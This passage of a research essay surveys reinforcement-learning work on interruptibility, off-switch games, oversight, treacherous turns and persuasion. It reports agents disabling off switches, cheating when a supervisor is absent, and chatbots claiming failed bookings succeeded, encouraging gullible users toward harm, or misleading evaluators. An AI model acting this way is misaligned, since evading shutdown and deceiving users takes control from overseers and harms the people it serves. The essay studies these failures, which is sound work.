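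The guarantee can also fail when several agents learn at once. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. A passenger in the front car sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when the second car is close behind, so the second car gains by following too closely. The second car learns from interruptions even though nobody has ever interrupted it, because the front car is part of its environment. They show that an algorithm that is safe for a single learner can lose this property when each learner sees only its own actions. If the learners can detect interruptions, removing certain experiences from their data restores the property.

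### When something changes the agent's action

It would be convenient if the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning explained everything, but it doesn't. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one piece to the usual Markov decision process, a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. Normally this probability is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. For an operator who takes over with probability $p$ and follows a policy of her own, it is

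$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = p\,\pi_{\text{operator}}(a \mid s) + (1-p)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The same function can describe a safety filter that blocks certain actions or a damaged motor that sometimes fails.

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on the off-switch grid and on a small version of another environment from Leike and colleagues, in which the agent passes a flask of whisky on its way to some gold. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward, but afterwards 90 per cent of the agent's actions are random.

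| Algorithm | What it learns from | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available next | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action its own policy would choose next | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that really happens next | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | The total reward of each whole policy | Yes | No |

Q-learning converges on the policy that would be best if nothing ever changed its actions. Virtual Sarsa does too, even though it is on-policy, so being on-policy doesn't determine whether an algorithm takes overrides into account. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. It therefore has a reason to avoid situations where overrides are likely, but not to prefer actions that are less likely to trigger an immediate override. Its equations sometimes have no solution. The evolution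 strategy tries whole policies and keeps what scores well, so it responds to anything that affects total reward. In a further test with a simulated overseer, it got the most reward, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored the overseer, got little reward and left the flaw in the reward function easy to see.

Every algorithm in the table behaves in a way its designers don't want in one of the two grids. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone, but it fails to learn that whisky will make it stumble. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can get the behavior they want in both grids by choosing how to record each event. If they record the action the agent intended and treat the stumble as an effect of the environment, even Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

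This probably explains why Riedl and Harrison's agent disabled the button even though it used Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong had proved safe. Riedl and Harrison don't say how the updates handled the remote-controlled moves. If the software recorded those moves as results of the agent's own choices, the agent would have learned that it sometimes gets moved out of the blue cell, and the proof wouldn't apply.

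Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, an early policy gradient algorithm, on a problem in which three actions earn 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the first action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt say it behaves differently from all the other algorithms they analysed, and they leave a precise account to future work.

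### The algorithms behind language-model agents

REINFORCE's odd behaviour matters because its descendants now train language models. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) notes that policy gradient methods are the most common reinforcement learning algorithms for language models after pretraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO, which compares several attempts at one task, as "rapidly becoming the standard" for agents that use tools over many steps.

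Current agents are trained with close relatives of A2C, the algorithm whose agent pressed the button in 2017. PPO (2017) and GRPO (2024) are both on-policy, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, although researchers have also developed off-policy versions. A2C is also on-policy. According to *SIPO* (2026), A2C used a second network to estimate how much better than expected an action had turned out. PPO built on this and limited how far each update could move the policy, and GRPO replaced the estimate with a comparison across a group of attempts.

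Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. An operator stops four of them, which score 0, and the other four finish and score 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average, 0.5, and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5. Each finished attempt gets +1 and each stopped attempt gets −1, and training makes everything the model did in the finished attempts somewhat more likely. If the operator chose at random, then over many groups this favours no particular behaviour. But if some behaviour made a stop less likely, it will appear more often in the finished attempts and training will strengthen it, even if the algorithm has no representation of an operator.

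Switching to an off-policy algorithm might not help. Q-learning is protected when an operator replaces the agent's action with another, but not when the operator ends the run. The early end is then part of how the environment works, and Q-learning will learn from it as it would from anything else. Developers could discard the interrupted runs, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias.

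I am inferring this from how GRPO works. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems don't cover it, and Langlois and Everitt didn't test it. REINFORCE's strange result is a good reason not to assume that a policy gradient method will find whatever earns the most reward. I still expect a GRPO-trained agent to adapt to interruptions that regularly reduce its reward and that it can influence. If nobody interrupts it during training, or if interruptions don't reduce its reward, it is closer to the agent that encountered the button only after training. The comparison is imperfect because a pretrained model has already read about off switches, and shutdown tests on language models are better evidence for that case.

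### Nobody on the grid

In the story behind the off-switch grid, the agent sometimes has to stop to avoid colliding with other warehouse workers, but Leike and colleagues note that these workers are "not shown". In Langlois and Everitt's version, the agent observes only a single whole number at each step, which encodes its position and whether it has pressed the button. Riedl and Harrison do include a simulated human, but it walks the same circuit whatever the agent does and has no reason for pressing the button.

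These agents could learn how a stop affects their task, but not why a person would order one. A2C's training favoured a route that crossed a particular square because runs that did so ended with more points. If the tile had stood for a faulty floor panel instead of a worker's safety, A2C would have received the same numbers and learned the same policy.

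## Operators and oversight: learning about someone who watches and decides

An interruption tile stops a robot with a fixed probability, and a learner that knows this probability has nothing more to learn about the tile. An operator decides whether to stop the robot based on which outcomes she wants and what she believes the robot is doing. Her beliefs depend on the part of the warehouse she can see, and they may be wrong. She also responds to what the robot does, and may watch it closely for the rest of the shift after it drops a crate. Predicting what she will do in an unfamiliar situation therefore requires some idea of what she has noticed and what she cares about. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others see, believe and want "theory of mind."

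A learner benefits from theory of mind only if its reward depends on predictions it couldn't make by a simpler method, such as remembering where it usually gets penalised.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a decision that depends on an operator's judgment. A robot is considering an action but isn't sure its operator would want it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's payoff is whatever the outcome is worth to her, and being off is worth 0.

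Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for someone who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

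Real operators make mistakes. If she makes the wrong call with probability $e$, she allows only $1-e$ of the good actions and lets through $e$ of the bad ones, so waiting is worth

$$6(1-e) - 4e = 6 - 10e.$$

This falls to 2 at $e = 0.4$, and beyond that point the robot does better by acting at once. More generally, a robot that thinks its action is good with probability $g$, where $g$ is over one half, should defer only if $e < 1-g$, that is, if she errs less often than it would. A robot that is 95 per cent sure should defer only to someone who is wrong less than one time in 20. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

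In the paper's own model of human error, the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action worth $U$ with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 10$, she is wrong 27 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake and 48 per cent of the time when only 1 point is. A robot that is 60 per cent sure of its choice should ask her about the large decision and make the small one itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this model as unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs.

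The argument fails if her choice doesn't depend on the value of the action. If she switches the robot off at random half the time, waiting is worth 1, which is worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to being struck by lightning, which also gives a robot no reason to defer. The same is true of Riedl and Harrison's simulated human, who had no reason for pressing the button.

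The robot in this game already knows the rules and works out the answer from them. A learner that plays thousands of rounds with the same operator can instead try each option, find that they average 2, 0 and 6, and settle on the third, which is to defer to her. There is a good reason to defer in this game, but a learner can act on it without representing the operator or understanding anything about her.

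### When neither side sees everything

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) removes this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and both parties receive the same payoff, which is 0 if the code is not run.

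| Version (only the user sees this) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the operator's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. Running everything without asking averages 1/2. The best plan is to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which averages 7/4. This plan bypasses the operator half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly the same goals, because asking doesn't tell her which code she is deciding about.

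The assistant could always defer without losing anything if it could report everything it has observed, or if the user already knew everything it knew. Between these extremes, giving the user more information does not always increase deference and can reduce it. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both kinds of code when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it is best for the assistant to ask about only one kind. The average payoff then rises from 1 to 4/3, whereas it would have reached only 7/6 if the assistant had kept asking about both. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the assistant less information can make it defer less.

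The operator's beliefs about the robot's knowledge matter too. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grasp is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent, so she expects to gain 49 and would let the robot proceed. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her mind, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack may well fall into the aisle.

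She would step in if she thought the chance was above about 34 per cent. If she took the robot's asking as a sign that it had found something wrong, she would stop the grasp. A robot that understood her would see that she cares about the shelf but is wrong about it. Changing her beliefs is a further lesson, in persuasion. Tong also shows that the problem can shrink over repeated rounds, as she sees how the robot's proposals turn out and learns what its questions mean.

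These results are about ideal reasoners, not trained ones. In the file game, a learner facing one fixed user needs only two habits, running legacy code and asking about modern code. It could pick up both by trial and error without learning why the user refuses.

### Supervisors in small simulations

A second grid from Leike and colleagues' 2017 suite includes a supervisor. The agent has to reach a goal, and the short route crosses a tile where it loses 30 points if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present at random in half the episodes, and the agent can observe whether it is there. Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to take the long route every time, so their hidden performance score subtracts 30 points whenever the agent crosses the tile, even if the supervisor is absent. A2C and Rainbow both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was away.

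Like the interruption tile, this supervisor has no beliefs, and nothing the agent does affects when she comes, what she notices or how she reacts, so a red light could take her place. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. The comparison is apt because nobody thinks the software in those cars understood regulators.

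They suggest random inspections as a possible remedy. If the agent couldn't tell whether the supervisor was present, it would lose 15 points on average by crossing the tile, so the short route would be worth taking only if it saved more than 15 steps. For a shortcut that saves 6 steps, inspecting slightly more than one episode in five would be enough to deter the agent. An agent trained this way would learn how often inspections happen, but again nothing about the inspector.

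Another of their environments comes closer to containing an operator, although they designed it to test something else. The agent chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In one room, a friend predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In another, a foe predicts the same way but puts the reward in the box the agent is less likely to pick. Both have something like a belief about the agent and respond to what it does. A2C did almost as well as possible in every room. But Leike and colleagues trained it separately in each one, so it never had to work out whether it was dealing with a friend or a foe. It only had to learn to stick to one box in the friend's room and to choose at random in the foe's.

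In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the overseer learns as well. At each step, the agent either goes ahead or asks, and the overseer either trusts it or gets ready to intervene. The overseer intervenes only if it is ready and the agent asks. On a grid with lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava, the overseer learned to intervene there, and together they reached the goal without touching the lava. The overseer helped even though it had no information about the goal and picked at random among the moves that avoided lava. Overman and Bayati then trained two language models in the two roles on simulated office and household tasks, and safety violations fell. On the grid, the agent could have learned only a simple habit of asking near lava. The language models had already been trained on a great deal of text about people, so their success doesn't show that the game taught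 them what an overseer is.

### An attempt to produce a treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" describes an AI that cooperates with people until it is powerful enough to pursue its own aims. In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) tried to get this behavior to arise in a small game. The learner earns rewards by running errands for a shopkeeper who can punish it. Halfway through each 200-step episode, it gains an ability that makes turning on him more rewarding than working for him.

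An earlier learner by Michaël Trazzi, which used Q-learning with a table of values, did behave as the story predicts, running errands for the first half and turning on the shopkeeper in the second. But Ashcraft and colleagues report that it had memorised an exact sequence of moves. The game always unfolded in the same way, and the learner failed completely if it started from a different square.

They then randomised the layout, adjusted the rewards so that the turn always earned more, and trained neural networks with PPO, but the turn never appeared. Once an agent had learned the errand, it stopped exploring and never discovered the turn. In terms of the five conditions, the reward was present but the learner didn't find it. Ashcraft and colleagues got the behaviour only by deliberately training it into the agents, and they say this isn't a true treacherous turn.

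They report the same about the absent-supervisor grid, where their agents learned to behave differently depending on whether the supervisor was present. They count this as trained-in behaviour, because having her there in half the episodes amounts to mixing two kinds of training. But Leike and colleagues also had her there half the time, and they described their agents as learning to cheat. The results are much the same, and we can't tell from either label what the agents understood. The failure to find a turn in the shopkeeper game is also weak evidence that one can't arise, since it comes from one small game and mainly one algorithm.

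### Does the label matter?

Ngo, who argued that environments are the bottleneck for AGI, objects to tests like these in general. He says they contain "suggestively-labelled components" that mean something to people reading the paper but aren't rich enough for the agent to develop the deliberate misbehaviour that worries people. He argues that an agent can misbehave deliberately only if it has a theory of mind and can foresee the consequences of its actions. A simpler agent may still do what researchers have labelled as misbehaviour, but without understanding it that way. He expected sufficiently advanced language models to have the understanding that simpler agents lack, and thought deliberate misbehaviour would be easiest to observe in 3D environments with several agents.

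The shopkeeper game supports his point. Trazzi's agent performed every step of a betrayal, but changing its starting square showed that it had only learned a list of moves. Leike and colleagues had already conceded much of his point. They write that their grids leave out every problem that comes from complexity, and they offer the grids as minimal checks, arguing that an algorithm that fails in such simple cases is unlikely to be safe in harder ones.

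I think both positions are sound, because they answer different questions. The grids show which behaviour a reward favours, and a system can do harm by following its reward without knowing that anyone is watching, as the diesel cars did. But the grids are poor evidence about whether a learner understands its overseer.

### Telling a model from a memory

A learner that models its overseer and one that has memorised when penalties come may behave identically throughout training. They come apart when something changes that matters to the overseer's mind but was never linked to a penalty. In the warehouse, a researcher could make changes like these after training and test what each learner expects:

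| Change | Memorised penalties | Model of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked crates block her view of an aisle | She will react to what happens there, because she is standing in her usual place | She won't react to what she can't see |
| Someone moves a crate while she is out | She will look for it where it is now | She will look where she last saw it |
| A new supervisor cares about breakages, not speed | She will object to speed, until many penalties show otherwise | She will object to breakages, once her first few reactions suggest it |

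The middle row is a version of the false-belief test that psychologists give to children. It distinguishes knowing what someone can see from knowing what she thinks. None of the grids described so far could be used for this test, because their supervisors never hold a false belief about the world.

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested something like the first row. They based their task on experiments in which low-ranking chimpanzees got more food when a dominant animal couldn't see some of it. In the simulation, a learner gains 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent can see. The dominant agent doesn't learn, and it sees the half of the grid in front of it. To choose correctly, the learner has to combine the dominant agent's position, the direction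 it is facing and the food's position.

The best learners took the food 93 per cent of the time when they should have and left it alone 99 per cent of the time when they shouldn't have taken it. Labash and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal activity, and for three of the four types of learner it reliably predicted whether the dominant agent saw the food. This is better evidence than behaviour alone, because the networks had inferred a fact about another agent's view that nobody had given them directly.

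This is still far from understanding an overseer. Training ran for 20 million steps with at most 100 steps per episode, so each learner went through at least 200,000 episodes. The best type of learner had only about 26,000 starting arrangements, and the final test used the same ones, so it had probably seen most of them several times. The environment also had no obstacles to block the view, unlike the chimpanzee experiments. Labash and colleagues call the result "level 0" perspective taking, because children and chimpanzees pass such tests without being trained on them. The learner had learned how the dominant's line of sight affected its own reward, but had no occasion to learn what the dominant wanted or believed.

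The form in which the learner received information also mattered. When the researchers trained networks only to answer whether the dominant could see the food, a map-like view from above worked best. When the agents also had to walk to the food, only those that saw and moved relative to their own position learned the task well. An environment can contain all the information a learner needs about an overseer, but in a form that the learner doesn't learn to use through reward.

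### Why one overseer isn't enough

An agent with a single overseer can do as well by memorizing her habits as by understanding her. Understanding gives the agent an advantage only if the environment includes overseers who differ in ways that affect reward, and the agent has to deal with new ones.

The off-switch example illustrates how much a learner can gain by telling operators apart. Suppose half the operators are careful and wrong 10 per cent of the time, and half are careless and wrong 50 per cent. Deferring is worth 5 with a careful operator and 1 with a careless one, while acting alone is always worth 2. A learner that defers to everyone averages 3. One that can tell the operators apart defers to the careful ones, acts alone with the rest, and averages 3.5.

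If careless operators wear red badges, the learner can get the extra half point by memorising the colour. Without badges, it has to judge each operator by what she does. Suppose it sees one of her decisions and finds out whether she was right. If she was wrong, the chance that she is careless rises from 50 to 83 per cent and the value of deferring to her falls to 1.67, so the learner should act alone. If she was right, it should keep deferring. Using that single observation raises its average from 3 to 3.1. It can get closer to 3.5 only if it stays with the same operator long enough to see many of her decisions. An environment that replaced the operator after every task would not reward learning about her, however many operators it contained. Even in the best case, judging operators individually adds only half a point to the 3 points the learner gets by deferring to all of them, so training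 would encourage it only weakly.

Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues showed that a network can learn to infer goals from varied examples. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), a network watched agents move around small grids with randomly placed walls and four objects. The agents valued the objects differently, and some were penalized so heavily for each step that they usually went to the nearest one. After seeing how an agent had behaved on earlier grids, the network could predict what that agent would do on a new one, which it couldn't have done with habits tied to one layout. But the network only watched, and as Labash and colleagues point out, it could see everything and learned from the correct answers instead of from reward. A learner in the warehouse would have to make the same inferences from a partial view while doing its own job, and its reward would depend only indirectly on whether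 it had judged someone correctly.

The operators also need to differ in their aims and beliefs. Changing only their clothes or walking routes would teach a learner to ignore those details. To learn about aims, it needs operators who object to different things in the same situation. To learn about beliefs, it needs situations in which an operator acts on a mistaken belief about what is happening. If every operator reacts only to what she can see at that moment, the learner will learn about lines of sight but not about beliefs, however many operators it encounters.

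## Persuasion: learning that people's beliefs can be changed

The learner that took food only when a dominant agent couldn't see it had to work out what that agent saw, but it couldn't tell the agent anything. A learner that can speak can also change what others believe. Persuasion here means changing what a listener does by changing what she believes or wants. It can be honest, as when a robot convinces its supervisor that a shelf is about to collapse.

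### How words turn into reward

Suppose the warehouse has a shortcut behind a gate that only the supervisor can open, and the robot can send her the message "the aisle is clear". For training to reinforce sending the message, it must make her more confident that the aisle is clear, that confidence must lead her to open a gate she would otherwise have kept shut, and the open gate must let the robot deliver more crates.

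The easiest way to program this supervisor is to have her open the gate whenever the message arrives. The robot then learns to send the message every time, and it would learn the same thing if the message were a meaningless beep. A list of messages and their effects would describe such a supervisor completely, however many messages she responds to.

Now give her a belief. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the aisle is clear, and she opens the gate if her estimate rises above 50 per cent. She also thinks the robot's reports are right 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the message raises her estimate to

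$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63,$$

so she opens the gate. If recent mistakes have convinced her that the reports are right only 60 per cent of the time, the same message raises her estimate to just 0.39, and the gate stays shut. It also stays shut if she trusts the robot as before but has just heard a crash from the aisle and starts at 10 per cent, because the message then gets her only to 0.31.

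To predict how the message will affect her, the robot has to keep track of what she already thinks and how much she trusts it. As with theory of mind, the robot could still memorise a handful of cases, so the environment must also vary the listeners and situations.

### When the listener also keeps the score

The supervisor at the gate affects the robot's reward only through what she does, since a crate earns one point whatever she thinks of it. Language models, by contrast, often learn from people's ratings, so their reward depends directly on the listener's opinion.

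Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this case formally. An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. They add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, and the rule for what happens next becomes

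$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

so an action can change both the world and the person who judges it.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each one at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and each step counts as Bob sees it at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps then earns

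$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

This loses points over one step, breaks even over two, and gains points over three or more. If the run never ends, it is worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.5. In the earlier example, protection from the operator became worthwhile only above 0.91, so an agent needs much less foresight to benefit from influence that works at once and lasts.

The result depends on whether Bob's original or final opinion counts. If every step is scored by his original opinion, the system has no incentive to convert him, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when scoring starts, the best policy is to keep him one. If his final opinion counts, converting him raises the score even in a single step, because he has already changed when he gives it. Carroll and colleagues liken this case to the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which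 people rate a model's answers after reading them. They compare eight objectives and find that each either leaves some incentive for unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

A shorter horizon doesn't reliably remove the incentive either. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next click will show it, while one that optimizes over a longer period may not.

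Manipulation and teaching can also produce the same scores. A pupil who hates her first algebra lesson and enjoys all the later ones has the same pattern of scores as Bob. Carroll and colleagues note that changing an example's story, but not its mathematics, can make the influence seem welcome. A learner trained on those scores would find out that it can change its listener, but its reward would not depend on whether it should.

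### Incentives that training hides

Training doesn't always teach a system to respond to an incentive that exists. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its readers more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to pursue it even with unlimited experience, and revealed if it would.

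The test was a game in which an agent repeatedly cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. With the discount factor at 0, only the immediate reward should matter, and ordinary training did produce agents that defected.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner's update rule still took no account of future rewards, but learners that usually cooperated had higher scores when the software compared them, so it copied them.

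Training that chooses between whole learners can favour an action for its later benefits, even with an episode boundary or a low discount factor. A company would be doing something similar if it tried several versions of a chatbot and kept the one whose users were happiest after a month.

Selection wasn't always necessary. Q-learning, also with a discount factor of 0, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. It seldom changed its action, so its data mostly showed cooperation following cooperation, which scores 0, and defection following defection, which scores −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was at any single step.

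Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site where seeing an article makes readers more interested in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused extra change only in those that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. Rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit later from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the simple game but didn't work on the news site. Because the readers are formulas and the recommender never argues with them, it could learn that its choices change its audience, but not how an argument changes someone's mind.

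### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Language models can simulate a listener who responds to what someone says. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the chatbot was trained to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and to avoid replies like those in the worst-rated sixteenth.

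In one of their four settings, the chatbot's reply affects a user's decision, which in turn affects the chatbot's reward. A user who is unsure about doing something harmful, such as taking up gambling, asks for advice. A model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead after reading the reply, and the software uses that probability to pick the user's decision at random. Users who go ahead enjoy it and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The trained chatbot left out the drawbacks, and users went ahead much more often. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to lead to better ratings so consistently.

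In another setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to bring low ratings. The chatbot learned to talk the user out of booking, or to claim that the booking had gone through, which works by giving the user a false belief.

In the other two settings, a chatbot can score well by telling simulated users what they already want to hear, without changing anybody's mind. One setting simulated people with problems such as heavy drinking who wanted to hear that they should carry on, and the other simulated people who wanted agreement with their politics. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" because they think the chatbots mostly exploited flaws in how users rate replies and didn't change the users' underlying preferences.

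They then changed the users with personal problems so that only a susceptible minority gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the notes didn't say outright that a user was gullible. Common tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, since the chatbot behaved well with nearly everyone.

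This is better evidence of learning to tell listeners apart than anything from the small grids, and the incentive is clear, because only a chatbot that treats the two groups differently can get the highest total rating. But the clues were in plain English, and Llama's earlier training had included plenty of text about gullible people, so it could learn from the ratings which users rewarded encouragement without having to learn from them what gullibility is.

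The researchers simulated all the users and set them up to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward it. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough for chatbots to learn to give such advice. Conversations in the main experiments also lasted only one or two rounds. When the researchers allowed up to 10, training became unstable and didn't make the chatbots much more harmful.

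### Misleading the people who check answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models with PPO and had people judge the results in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. After training, the researchers paid 35 people to judge the answers, with 3 minutes for each, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with 10 minutes for each.

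No person took part in the training itself. For the questions, the reward came from software that the researchers had trained to imitate human judgments, using either verdicts about similar answers or general chatbot ratings. For the programs, the reward came from passing the two easiest tests, because the students tended to write only a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training |
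|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so people approved more of their work mainly because the mistakes were harder to spot. For example, their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and some included invented statistics. The software that scored the models was a fixed function, so earlier arguments did not affect how it scored later ones. A model can still learn from such software which arguments succeed, and here they succeeded with people too, but it can't learn that a listener's trust depends on what she has heard before.

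In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the original paper's code. The software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text, and the scoring software was never given the story. The model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and nothing could reward it for doing so, so it could improve only by sounding convincing. The original team told them that limited information was part of the design, because human judges often lack the full text too, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

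Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, used a newer Llama model and added step-by-step reasoning. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning explains part of the difference. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

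Wen's evaluators did approve more wrong answers after the training, but it is now doubtful that a well-built version of the same training would have this effect. The original paper also supports this doubt, because a model trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people much less often when it was wrong. A model gained most from learning to be convincing when the environment made it impossible to answer correctly.

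### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people with different personalities, who compared two messages at a time. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, on whichever message the majority chose. In a second version, the models also learned to predict what each simulated person had thought of the two messages.

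The trained models beat their original versions modestly, winning at most 57.5 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would be a tie. Models that also learned to predict listeners' thoughts did only slightly better than those that learned only from the choices. On average, they won 50.2 per cent of sales contests against those models, 51.2 per cent of election contests and 51.6 per cent of social media contests. If understanding listeners brings such a small advantage, reward alone will encourage it only weakly.

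False or harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The percentage increases in the paper's abstract look large because the problems were rare to begin with. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose by 189 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. In Llama's posts, the share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

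El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. The pitches' appeal therefore carried over from simulated customers to real people, at least for this model and task. The comparisons don't show whether false claims caused this preference.

The simulated customers never receive the product, so they can't discover that a description was wrong and stop trusting the seller. One trained model described a phone-style watch case as silicone, though the original description never mentioned the material. The gate example shows how much this matters. Suppose the aisle is clear on half of all shifts, and the robot gains 10 points whenever the gate opens, even if people are working in the aisle. The supervisor inspects the aisle after one shift in five. She believes every report until she catches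 a false one, and then she never believes the robot again.

An honest robot averages 5 points per shift. A robot that always reports a clear aisle earns 10 per shift until she catches it, with a 10 per cent chance each shift. Over $T$ shifts, it averages a total of $100(1-0.9^T)$ points. The lying robot leads by 65 to 50 after 10 shifts, but the honest one is ahead from the 17th shift and leads by 500 to 100 after 100 shifts. Training would have to add up reward over all those shifts for the robot to learn this. An environment with single messages or two-round conversations contains only the early part, where lying earns more.

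### Where persuasive ability comes from

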